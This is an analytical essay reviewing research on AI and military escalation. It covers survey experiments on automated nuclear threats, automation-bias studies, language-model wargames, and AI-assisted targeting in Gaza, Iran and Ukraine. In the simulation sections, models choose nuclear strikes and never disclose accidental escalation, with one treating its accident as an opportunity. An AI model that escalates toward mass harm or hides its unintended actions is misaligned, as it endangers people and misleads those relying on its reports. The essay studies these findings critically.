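In their scenario, it is 2030 and Russia has invaded Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, people keep control over the launch. In the other, Putin has switched on an AI system that will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect a NATO attack. In both, British and American intelligence confirm that he has given the order.

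The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the ordinary one.

| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for using force despite the threat | Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed it, against 10.9% | More than 13 points higher |
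| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not significantly | Higher |
| 117 MPs, 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% in both cases) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

The second survey used milder wording, leaving out a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Each MP read both versions of the threat in random order, which makes a difference easier to detect in a small sample.

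In theory, automation makes a threat more believable, and the target then backs down. Only the first public survey found both effects. In the second, respondents also found the automated threat more believable, but their willingness to use force did not fall significantly. The MPs became less willing to use force without finding the threat any more believable.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the decision-maker, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought voters would forgive a retreat more easily if the threat was unprecedented. The survey did not test either explanation.

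These results give governments a reason to automate that Horowitz's argument about second-strike capability leaves out. A state that is confident it could retaliate might still want to automate to frighten an opponent. The public's fear of accidents could even help that state, because an opponent who expects a mistake has another reason to back down.

The experiment probably overstates the benefit of automation in a real crisis. In the scenario, intelligence agencies told respondents that the system was on, but a real government would struggle to prove that its software was on. Many respondents also refused to give in. In the first survey, 42% to 47% supported using force, depending on the version they read.

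### Whether people accept a computer's mistake

The Patriot crews of 2003 received wrong information from their own computers, and a larger group of experiments examines how people handle such errors. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer.

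People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust AI too much, and this bias levelled off among the best informed. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the survey's knowledge questions correctly, so the best-informed group can have included few real experts.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, anyone who looked carefully could find the right answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials, and the civilians did so in 9.0%.

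Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates of switching to the wrong answer were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task. At those rates, if software misidentified 50 aircraft, cadets would switch to the wrong answer about four times and civilians about nine times.

The rates could be higher with real military software if it is more accurate than the AI in the experiment, which was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people accept more errors from automation that is consistently accurate. A very reliable system may therefore make fewer mistakes while its operators catch a smaller share of them.

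The cadets' training may explain their better results, but the study can't prove it. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the cadets took it in 2025. The cadets were also better at the task before they received any advice. During practice, they correctly identified 77% of aircraft, while the civilians identified 52%, barely better than guessing. The adjusted estimates account for this difference in skill, but not for every other difference between West Point cadets and students in Sweden or Japan.

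The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when testing was still under way (4.6%). The civilians barely distinguished between the two. Patriot operators had learned to trust their software, so training people to recognize when to doubt such software could be useful.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of trials, which would be a serious problem for armies that want to use such tools. This figure deserves less weight because it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. The researchers count 516 trials for the cadets, who faced only about 524 easy trials with AI advice in total (236 cadets × 5 trials × 4/9). A cadet who kept an answer that the AI agreed with may therefore appear to have rejected its advice. The researchers do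 acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI.

### From imaginary crises to real ones

Uncertainty about a rival's AI had opposite effects in two of these experiments. CSIS's players struck harder when they did not understand Purple's AI, while the MPs became less willing to fight when a computer controlled Russia's response. This is possibly because Purple had already bombed Green's forces, whereas the MPs could still keep Britain out of the war. People may respond to uncertainty cautiously while they have a peaceful way out, but use force once they think they have lost it. An experiment could test this by having players with and without a peaceful way out face the same unknown AI.

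RAND's game suggested that crewed systems may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. Lin-Greenberg's results may explain why, since an enemy who kills a crew can expect retaliation. A government that replaces its crews with drones may therefore face more attacks, each less likely to start a war.

None of these controlled experiments tested how people would respond to an attack that the other side blamed on its own software, although that is the central case for accidental escalation.

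Lin-Greenberg notes that low stakes and short timetables may make people take more risks in a wargame than they would in a real crisis. If so, restraint in a game is better evidence of how people would act in a real crisis than aggression is. A team that orders an airstrike on Katunia might hesitate if the pilots and the consequences were real, while a team that refuses to bomb even in a game would probably also refuse in a real crisis.

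Participants' jobs also affect what the results can show. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 pairs of experiments in which political elites generally responded to changes in a scenario in the same way as the public. In their own study, however, MPs and members of the public disagreed about whether automation made a threat more believable. Lin-Greenberg's players came from the military, which advises on such decisions but does not usually make them, so their answers are better evidence of what commanders would tell a president than of what the president would do.

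All three of Lin-Greenberg's teams that lost a crew recommended strikes. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, Soviet officers shot down an American reconnaissance plane without Moscow's authorisation, killing its pilot. President Kennedy did not retaliate, but he said that the United States should destroy the missile sites if they fired on more planes.

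## Crises simulated with language models

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, learns from huge amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever it receives. Given a description of a crisis and a list of options, it can continue with a decision and reasons for it. Researchers can therefore have a model play a president in a wargame.

### The first simulations

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which one model controlled eight fictional nations. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model summarised the consequences. The researchers ran the simulation ten times for each combination of five models and three starting scenarios: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

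Each action had a score, from −2 for de-escalation through 4 for posturing to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks, even from the neutral opening. They also kept building up their armed forces, although disarmament would have improved their nations' political stability. From the neutral opening, nuclear attacks made up 7% of actions for GPT-4-Base, which lacks the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. This model once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." From the same opening, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never made one.

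A nation can raise its score by taking more actions as well as worse ones, so a higher average does not always mean worse behavior. From the neutral opening, GPT-4 scored 9.8 on average and Llama-2-Chat 4.4, even though Llama-2-Chat used violence and GPT-4 never did. GPT-4 scored higher because it took about three times as many actions.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, with similar teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the scenario, an American carrier group faced a large number of Chinese maritime militia boats near Taiwan. After the players made their first recommendations, an AI-enabled American weapon misfired and caused casualties among the militia, and the players had to plan what to do next.

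GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on only 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets. Lamparth and colleagues claim only that models can be more aggressive than people, though later work sometimes cites the study as proof that they are.

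The models were poor at imitating a group of people. Their simulated discussions contained little disagreement, and describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the result. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when the researchers added the president's priorities to its instructions, even though those priorities included avoiding escalation.

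Developers have since replaced all the models in these two studies, so their rates of escalation are now mostly of historical interest.

### A nuclear crisis in 21 games

Kenneth Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London, used the more recent models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

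In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, and the two did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options had numerical values, hidden from the models, that ranged from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Nuclear signalling began at 125, a limited nuclear strike was 450, and a threat to destroy major cities was 850. The side that chose the action with the higher value gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game.

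| Model | Reached 450 or higher | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Wins and losses, no deadline | Wins and losses, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 187 | 198 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 183 | 180 | 1–3 | 3–5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 78 | 200 | 0–4 | 6–2 |

Payne presents the percentages in the second column as rates of tactical nuclear use, but they are slightly too high because they also count threats at 850 and 950, which a side could make without having fired anything.

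The study's most quoted number, 95%, is the share of games (20 of the 21) in which both sides engaged in at least nuclear signalling. But a later passage in the paper gives 95% as the share of games with tactical nuclear use, and so does King's College London's own announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts the share with tactical nuclear use at about 75%.

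The rates for each model set limits on the true figure. They imply that a side reached 450 or higher 32 times out of 42. Each game has two sides, so this happened in at least 16 of the 21 games. It happened in at most 20, because neither side went above 125 when GPT-5.2 played itself. The share of games with tactical use was therefore at most 95%, and could be that high only if every threat counts as a use.

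Even the lower figures are high. The models are "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold", Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). When one side took a nuclear action at the signalling level or above, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

In about 650 decisions, the models never chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action they chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times.

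Payne calls this puzzling and suggests that training may have made escalation easier to learn than giving in. A simpler explanation is that a sensible player who took the game at face value would seldom concede under its rules. A side that conceded would lose territory, the only thing that decided the winner, and the rules gave no points for keeping people alive. The scenarios also warned leaders about the consequences of looking weak. In the alliance scenario, for example, backing down would cause partners to defect.

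The rules may not fully explain the models' behavior, since the models in the Rivera study kept arming even though disarmament had rewards. Rerunning Payne's game with points for surviving citizens would help test whether the models still refuse to give ground.

### Deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, when whoever held more territory won. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation level rose from 175 in games without a deadline to 900 in games with one. A country at 175 moves tactical nuclear weapons forward, while 900 falls between threatening the enemy's cities and making final preparations to destroy them.

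In one game, the two countries competed for mineral deposits, and the winner would take everything on turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on that last turn. It wrote in its reasoning that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

The deadlines were set in turns, not minutes, so this result bears on only one part of the speed claim, the fear of losing quickly. A model went through the same steps on the last turn as on the first, and nothing forced it to think faster, but it had no later turn in which to recover. The result doesn't bear on the hurried judgement of an officer who has three minutes to assess a warning.

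The effect of the deadlines is also hard to separate from that of the scenarios, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without. Some of their prompts strongly encouraged nuclear war. The prompt for the first-strike scenario included the statement that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". Another included the statements that the model's government would be overthrown and that "all options must be considered". Prompts like these might lead a model to escalate even without a deadline.

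The contest for minerals is a fairer comparison because the losing country would survive. GPT-5.2 peaked at 450 and 725 in its two games of that scenario, compared with 125 to 450 in its games without a deadline. Payne adds in an appendix that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when the deadline was not enforced. This would suggest that the deadline caused the escalation, but he gives no figures for those rounds and omits the scenario from his list of those without deadlines. Playing every scenario with and without a deadline would show whether the deadline was the cause.

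The change also appeared in only one of the three models, GPT-5.2. The average actions of Claude and Gemini hardly changed under a deadline, perhaps because both were already aggressive without one. A government that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have thought it the safest of the three.

### Accidents that only one side knew about

Whenever a side chose an action at 125 or higher, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps further up the list. That side learned about the accident, but its opponent saw only the resulting action. At least one accident happened in 18 of the 21 games.

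Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (950), and in another it chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes (725) that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The simulation raised both choices to all-out war (1,000). Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, on the fourth turn of a first-strike game. Several of the paper's footnotes describe the accidental outcomes as GPT-5.2's own choices, which contradicts the main text and makes those choices look more reckless than they were.

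Payne set the odds of an accident himself, so the number of accidents is not evidence of how often real systems would fail. But the two wars show that an accident's consequences depend on what a country was already doing. From 125, an accident could at worst produce a nuclear threat at 350, while from 725 the same three-step error destroyed a capital city. This is a reason to keep forces, whether controlled by people or machines, away from the upper steps in a crisis.

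After an accident, the simulation privately notified the model responsible that the escalation was unintended and prompted it to consider saying so. No model did. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now see it as unpredictable, and treated this as an opportunity. Models also interpreted their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression.

Officials might do the same, but they would have other ways to explain themselves, such as telephoning the other government or offering compensation, as the United States did after Iran Air 655. Payne's models could communicate only through announced intentions and public statements, and the rules did not reward honesty. Both accidental wars also ended their games, so neither side had a later turn in which to apologise.

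### The same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested language models without an opponent or a score. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences. They put each prompt to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 responses.

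In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The combined share of answers recommending the two nuclear options ranged from 8% for ERNIE, made by China's Baidu, to 23% for GLM, made by another Chinese developer. Almost all of these answers recommended threats. No model recommended using a nuclear weapon in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

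This result seems hard to reconcile with the previous study, especially since GPT-5.2 took part in both. Part of the gap arises because one study counted games and the other counted answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, it would use one at least once in about 28% of games (1 − 0.98¹⁶), still far below GPT-5.2's 64%. The rest of the gap could come from the scoring, opponents that kept escalating, or the threats included in Payne's figure.

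The answers also varied when nothing about the question had changed except the order of the options.

| Model | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear, others not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

If a model recommends a nuclear option one time in five for a particular crisis, an official who asks once will probably not see that recommendation, but one who asks five times has a 67% chance of seeing it at least once. An official who already favours a nuclear threat could keep asking until the model recommended one.

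Gemini gave the most consistent answers, but they were not always restrained. It was the most likely model both to recommend no escalation (58% of answers) and to recommend nuclear use (1.9%). Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so we don't know how consistent a human expert would be.

Changing which country the models advised affected their recommendations more than adding alarming language did. They recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real policy, since countries differ in how readily they threaten nuclear use, and the models often mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

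The alarming sentences described a threat to the country's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. They increased nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and had no significant effect on the other five models. The small change for GPT-5.2 is weak evidence that frightening language alone did not cause its jump from 175 to 900 in Payne's games. But answering a multiple-choice question is very different from playing a long game against an opponent, and Payne's prompts were much more forceful.

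Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of what an adviser would normally suggest. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all four subjects, the models' alternatives mostly combined the existing options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

### Instructions that reduce escalation

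If small changes in wording affect a model's recommendations, users might be able to make it more cautious. Elbaum and Panter tested this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) by partially repeating the Rivera game from the neutral opening. They used Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model with little safety training, because they expected it to be harder to restrain than larger models.

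The most effective change was instructing the model to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before acting, which cut the average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. A similar instruction to think about balancing goals against risks cut the score by 28%. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%.

They also lowered the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Lowering it from 1 to almost 0 cut the score by 48%. A lower temperature would probably also make answers more consistent, and Jensen and colleagues ran all their models at a temperature of 1.

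Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, since users with no technical training can reduce escalation so much through instructions, at no cost. They are right that a study of models without such instructions may exaggerate the danger from a carefully designed system. However, they tested only one model, with ten games for each change, and nations still escalated under the best instruction, though less. The score also ignores whether a nation achieved anything, so a country that surrendered on the first day would score very well.

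A more serious problem is that all eight nations ran on the same model with the same instructions. In a real crisis, a government controls only its own software's instructions. Payne's games without a deadline suggest what might happen if only one side's software showed restraint. GPT-5.2 did so, its opponents came to predict this, and it lost all four games against the other models. An instruction that is safe when every side uses it may be harmful to a side that uses it alone, and a government that noticed this would be tempted to remove it.

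If fewer than 50 words can halve a model's escalation score, a few careless words could also raise it.

### Advice to officials and weapons that act automatically

Elbaum and Panter give the example of a staff officer at US European Command who enters data about Russian troop movements and asks a language model for ways to deter an attack. The model's suggestions could depend on which model the command had bought, how the officer described the urgency, and chance. A single answer, however well written, would not reveal this. The officer could ask several times, in different words and with more than one model, and treat widely varying answers as a reason to distrust them all.

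These simulations did not test whether people would accept a model's advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear use, according to Jensen and colleagues, so a model's recommendation could lead to nuclear use only by influencing a person. West Point cadets rarely accepted an AI's wrong answer when they identified aircraft, but they could see the aircraft. An official often can't check a summary of an enemy's intentions in the same way. Researchers could measure the danger by giving some teams in a human wargame a language model as an adviser and checking whether they escalate further than teams without one.

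The simulations provide even less evidence about weapons that act automatically. A Patriot battery in automatic mode and a drone's guidance software do not process briefings about alliances or produce reasoning about looking weak. How readily a language model threatens nuclear war therefore does not indicate how often such a weapon would fire at the wrong target or how strongly it would fire back.

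The simulations also leave out speed. Each turn waited until both sides had finished, so running the models ten times faster would not have changed the game. Testing for a flash war would require the control software of two opposing forces, interacting without pauses for turns, and people given different amounts of time to intervene. Rival armed forces have obvious reasons not to share this software.

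These results would apply more directly if an armed force let a language model give orders without human approval. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues thought models were more likely to advise people than to act alone. But they warned that officials might come to rely on the advice and follow it with little thought, which would in effect leave the decisions to the model.

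## Automated targeting in current wars

Armies already use software that proposes targets, so current wars offer some evidence on whether officers check its advice or just follow it. Israel and the United States both say that people make the final decisions, but this doesn't establish how much those people know when they decide. In Ukraine, Russia appears to have used drones that nobody could call back after launch.

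### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The Israeli army has used a system called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to propose buildings to bomb and another called Lavender to propose people to target. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an article in the magazine +972 that relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, according to Fortune (2024), which summarised the article but could not verify it. People with high scores became potential targets for assassination, and at one point the list held as many as 37,000 names. The officers said the army knew Lavender was only 90% accurate. If that means one person in ten on the list was not a militant, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Some people were wrongly listed because they had the same name as a Hamas member, and others because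 they had a phone number that once belonged to one.

In a passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, one officer said they normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure that the target was male. Early in the war, the army reportedly did not require anyone to examine the raw intelligence or ask why Lavender had chosen a person.

The figure therefore comes from one person's account of one period and covers only Lavender. The Conversation repeats an earlier +972 report that the Gospel generates targets "almost automatically". That phrase describes how fast the system proposes targets and gives no information about how long officers spend on them.

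The army replied that the software only advises and that people still make the key decisions, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The officer's account is consistent with this, because someone who approves a bombing after 20 seconds has still made a decision. The disagreement is over what that decision was based on. Checking a target's sex will catch a woman whom Lavender marked by mistake, but it will miss a man who has a militant's old phone number, even if the officer spends an hour on the check.

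The army's records could settle much of this. If reviewers rejected far fewer than 10% of Lavender's proposals, they must have let through many errors that the army knew to expect. Without those records, outsiders have to weigh anonymous officers' accounts against the army's defense of its conduct.

### How approval becomes a formality

Reviews can become very short even if no one orders reviewers to hurry. If software proposes 300 targets a day and three reviewers each work eight hours without a break, they have an average of 4.8 minutes per target.

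Now suppose a proper check takes 15 minutes, because the reviewer has to find recent images and call another agency. The team can check 96 targets a day, which leaves a backlog of 204 after the first day and 1,428 after a week. The commander could keep up by expanding the team to ten people. Or the commander could let old proposals lapse, which is hard to defend if some of them concern people who are planning an attack. Shortening the check is easier. Reviewers will probably drop the slowest parts first, though the call to another agency may be the only step that could find information the software didn't have.

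The table assumes that 10% of proposals are wrong and that reviewers never reject a correct one. The shares of errors caught are invented.

| Time per target | Targets checked per day | Share of errors caught | Targets approved | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96 | 80% | 88 | 2 |
| 4.8 minutes | 300 | 30% | 291 | 21 |
| 20 seconds | 300 | 10% | 297 | 27 |

Shortening the check on each target from 15 minutes to 4.8 minutes gives the commander about three times as many targets and about 11 times as many wrong ones.

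Lack of time explains the second row but not the third. At 20 seconds each, the team would finish all 300 targets in 100 minutes of combined work, with more than 22 hours left. Three people would have to work that fast only if they received 4,320 proposals a day. A 20-second check at lower volumes suggests that the reviewers have stopped expecting to find anything wrong.

Reviewers may have little incentive to question the targets they are given. A reviewer who approves everything will be right nine times out of ten, and will hear little about the mistakes because the army may never learn who the dead man was. Rejecting a target means extra work and perhaps an argument with a commander. The West Point cadets had much more reason to be suspicious because their AI adviser was so often wrong.

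The average time per target also doesn't show whether the team spent longer on the targets that needed it. If 260 of the 300 targets were radars and launchers in empty desert that needed only a minute each, the team would have almost half an hour for each of the other 40. Dividing the time this way is sensible, but someone has to know which 40 targets are difficult.

### What officials have confirmed about Iran

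The United States and Israel began their war with Iran on 28 February 2026. On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), said that American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets and were using "advanced AI tools" to sift through data. He said that work that used to take hours or days now took seconds, but that people would always decide what to shoot and when. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he did not name any systems. In April he told reporters, "Humans are always in the loop in this process," according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

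Cooper confirmed that American forces used AI, but he did not say how long a person spends on a target, and his statements do not cover Israeli forces. The broadcaster RTÉ reports that the American operation used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which includes Anthropic's language model Claude.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and averaged about 500 a day up to Cooper's March statement. On 10 March, waves of strikes took place nearly every hour, according to WDEF's *U.S. has struck more than 5,500 targets inside Iran, Central Command says*.

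However, planners could have spent more than 86 seconds reviewing each target, because they chose the first day's targets before the war began and many of them could work at once. Checking each of 1,000 targets for 15 minutes would take 250 hours of work. A large headquarters that considered the work important could assign 32 people to finish it in one eight-hour shift.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Drop Site News, whose reporters spoke to teachers, parents and rescuers, counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's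 *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

Bloomberg's account relies on unnamed officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. They said the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and that the main US intelligence database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

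In late February 2026, staff entered the site into Maven along with other possible targets, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists took hours in earlier wars, but Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. Some Centcom personnel expected Maven to warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know why they expected this. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

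The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that any AI system decided by itself to bomb the school. The wrong classification also predated the war's hurried planning, and people can make the same kind of mistake without AI. In 1999, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners located a Yugoslav military agency at the wrong address, and their databases still listed the embassy at its old one.

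The argument against relying on Maven is that it left less time in which someone might have done a second check, while giving staff a reason to think the software had already done one. Trusting the software for that reason would be automation bias. More time would have helped only if staff had used it to consult a source other than the main database.

Accounts of the images that targeting officials did consult are not fully consistent. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a June New York Times report that the officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. But images from 2019 should have shown the walls and the playground. Perhaps the images were older than reported or not detailed enough, or perhaps nobody recognised what they showed.

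Many people could have stopped the strike. The usual process includes intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. If each of these six groups had an independent 50% chance of missing an error, all of them would miss it less than 2% of the time. But if they all rely on the same database entry, their chances of missing an error are not independent, and approvals after the first add little protection.

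No one on Centcom's civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and Centcom's had gone from ten people to one. If that person had tried to check 1,000 targets in an eight-hour day, they would have had 29 seconds for each, compared with 4.8 minutes if ten people had split the work. The officials said it is unclear whether a review would have revealed the school, but mapping nearby civilians was part of the team's work.

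Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said that it has already caught some anomalies. A check like this could be very useful, because software can check every target without getting tired, but its value depends on the data it can access. A program that searched only the main database would have found a Revolutionary Guard facility in Minab, as Centcom's staff did. Connecting the 2019 note to that database would have taken none of the reviewers' time.

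The Pentagon's report might show how long anyone examined the site and what Maven displayed. Pentagon officials plan to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Until then, readers must rely on accounts from officials who may prefer to blame staff cuts and software rather than their own commanders, and from a company with contracts to protect.

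UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, because the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. They did not need to determine what the software did to reach this conclusion. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* says they reached the same conclusion about a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people.

### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

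On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48 (Rzeczpospolita, *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*). On 24 August, the New York Times reported that an AI system had guided the drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence.

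The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model, and flew in a group of about six. According to Ukrainian officials and drone experts, Russian operators programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station. It carried images of the terrain, which it could compare with its camera view to stay on course. Near the station, the software selected the exact target, probably propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise.

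The drones had no antennas for contact with an operator, so the operators lost control at launch, well before the software chose a target. They could not see whether anyone had walked up to the tanks, or call the drones back if someone had.

Zaporizhzhia is about 14 kilometres from the front, so a drone flying at an assumed 100 kilometres an hour would take more than eight minutes to get there. A person with a video link would have had time to look, so the drone's speed did not rule out a human decision. Flying without a link has other advantages, because jamming cannot cut the drone off from its operator and the enemy has no pilot to hunt.

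How much the software decided is less certain. If this drone could attack only the propane tanks at the programmed station, it might count as semi-autonomous under the US directive on autonomous weapons. If it would have attacked any propane tank its camera detected on the way, it was fully autonomous. In either case, people chose to send explosives to a petrol station in a city, and a piloted drone could have killed the same three people.

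The physical evidence is indirect as well. The missing antenna doesn't prove that the drone selected its target, since it could have been following a fixed route. According to Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, the Times counters that such a drone would not need the small Nvidia computer that investigators found. But comparing camera images with stored terrain data also takes computing power, so the computer might have been there for navigation.

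The code is better evidence. Ukrainian officials said the computer was not encrypted and the code showed which objects the drone had been trained to attack, including propane tanks. Nvidia confirmed only that photographs showed its product, a Jetson Orin, which costs a few hundred dollars and which the company does not sell in Russia. Those photographs were of two other drones that had failed to explode, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Ukraine has an interest in alarming its allies about Russian weapons. Its account may still be true, but independent engineers would need to examine the code to confirm it.

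The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes these as the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this type. The claim comes from Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, who said it depends on the findings being correct. Ukraine has tested its own self-targeting drones in occupied Crimea. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says they killed no civilians, but outsiders can't easily check this.

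The first documented case may not have been the first, even among Russian drones. Russia had been testing AI-guided Molniyas since May, and had begun testing self-targeting on another drone, the V2U, some months before that. Investigators could identify the software because some drones failed to explode and the onboard computer was unencrypted. An earlier drone that exploded as intended might have left little to examine.

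### Did automation cause escalation?

A mistaken strike can kill a hundred children without changing what either government does next, so civilian deaths alone don't show that automation caused escalation. To show that, we would need an attack that software caused or made possible, a response that went beyond what the other side was already doing, and some evidence that the attack led to the response.

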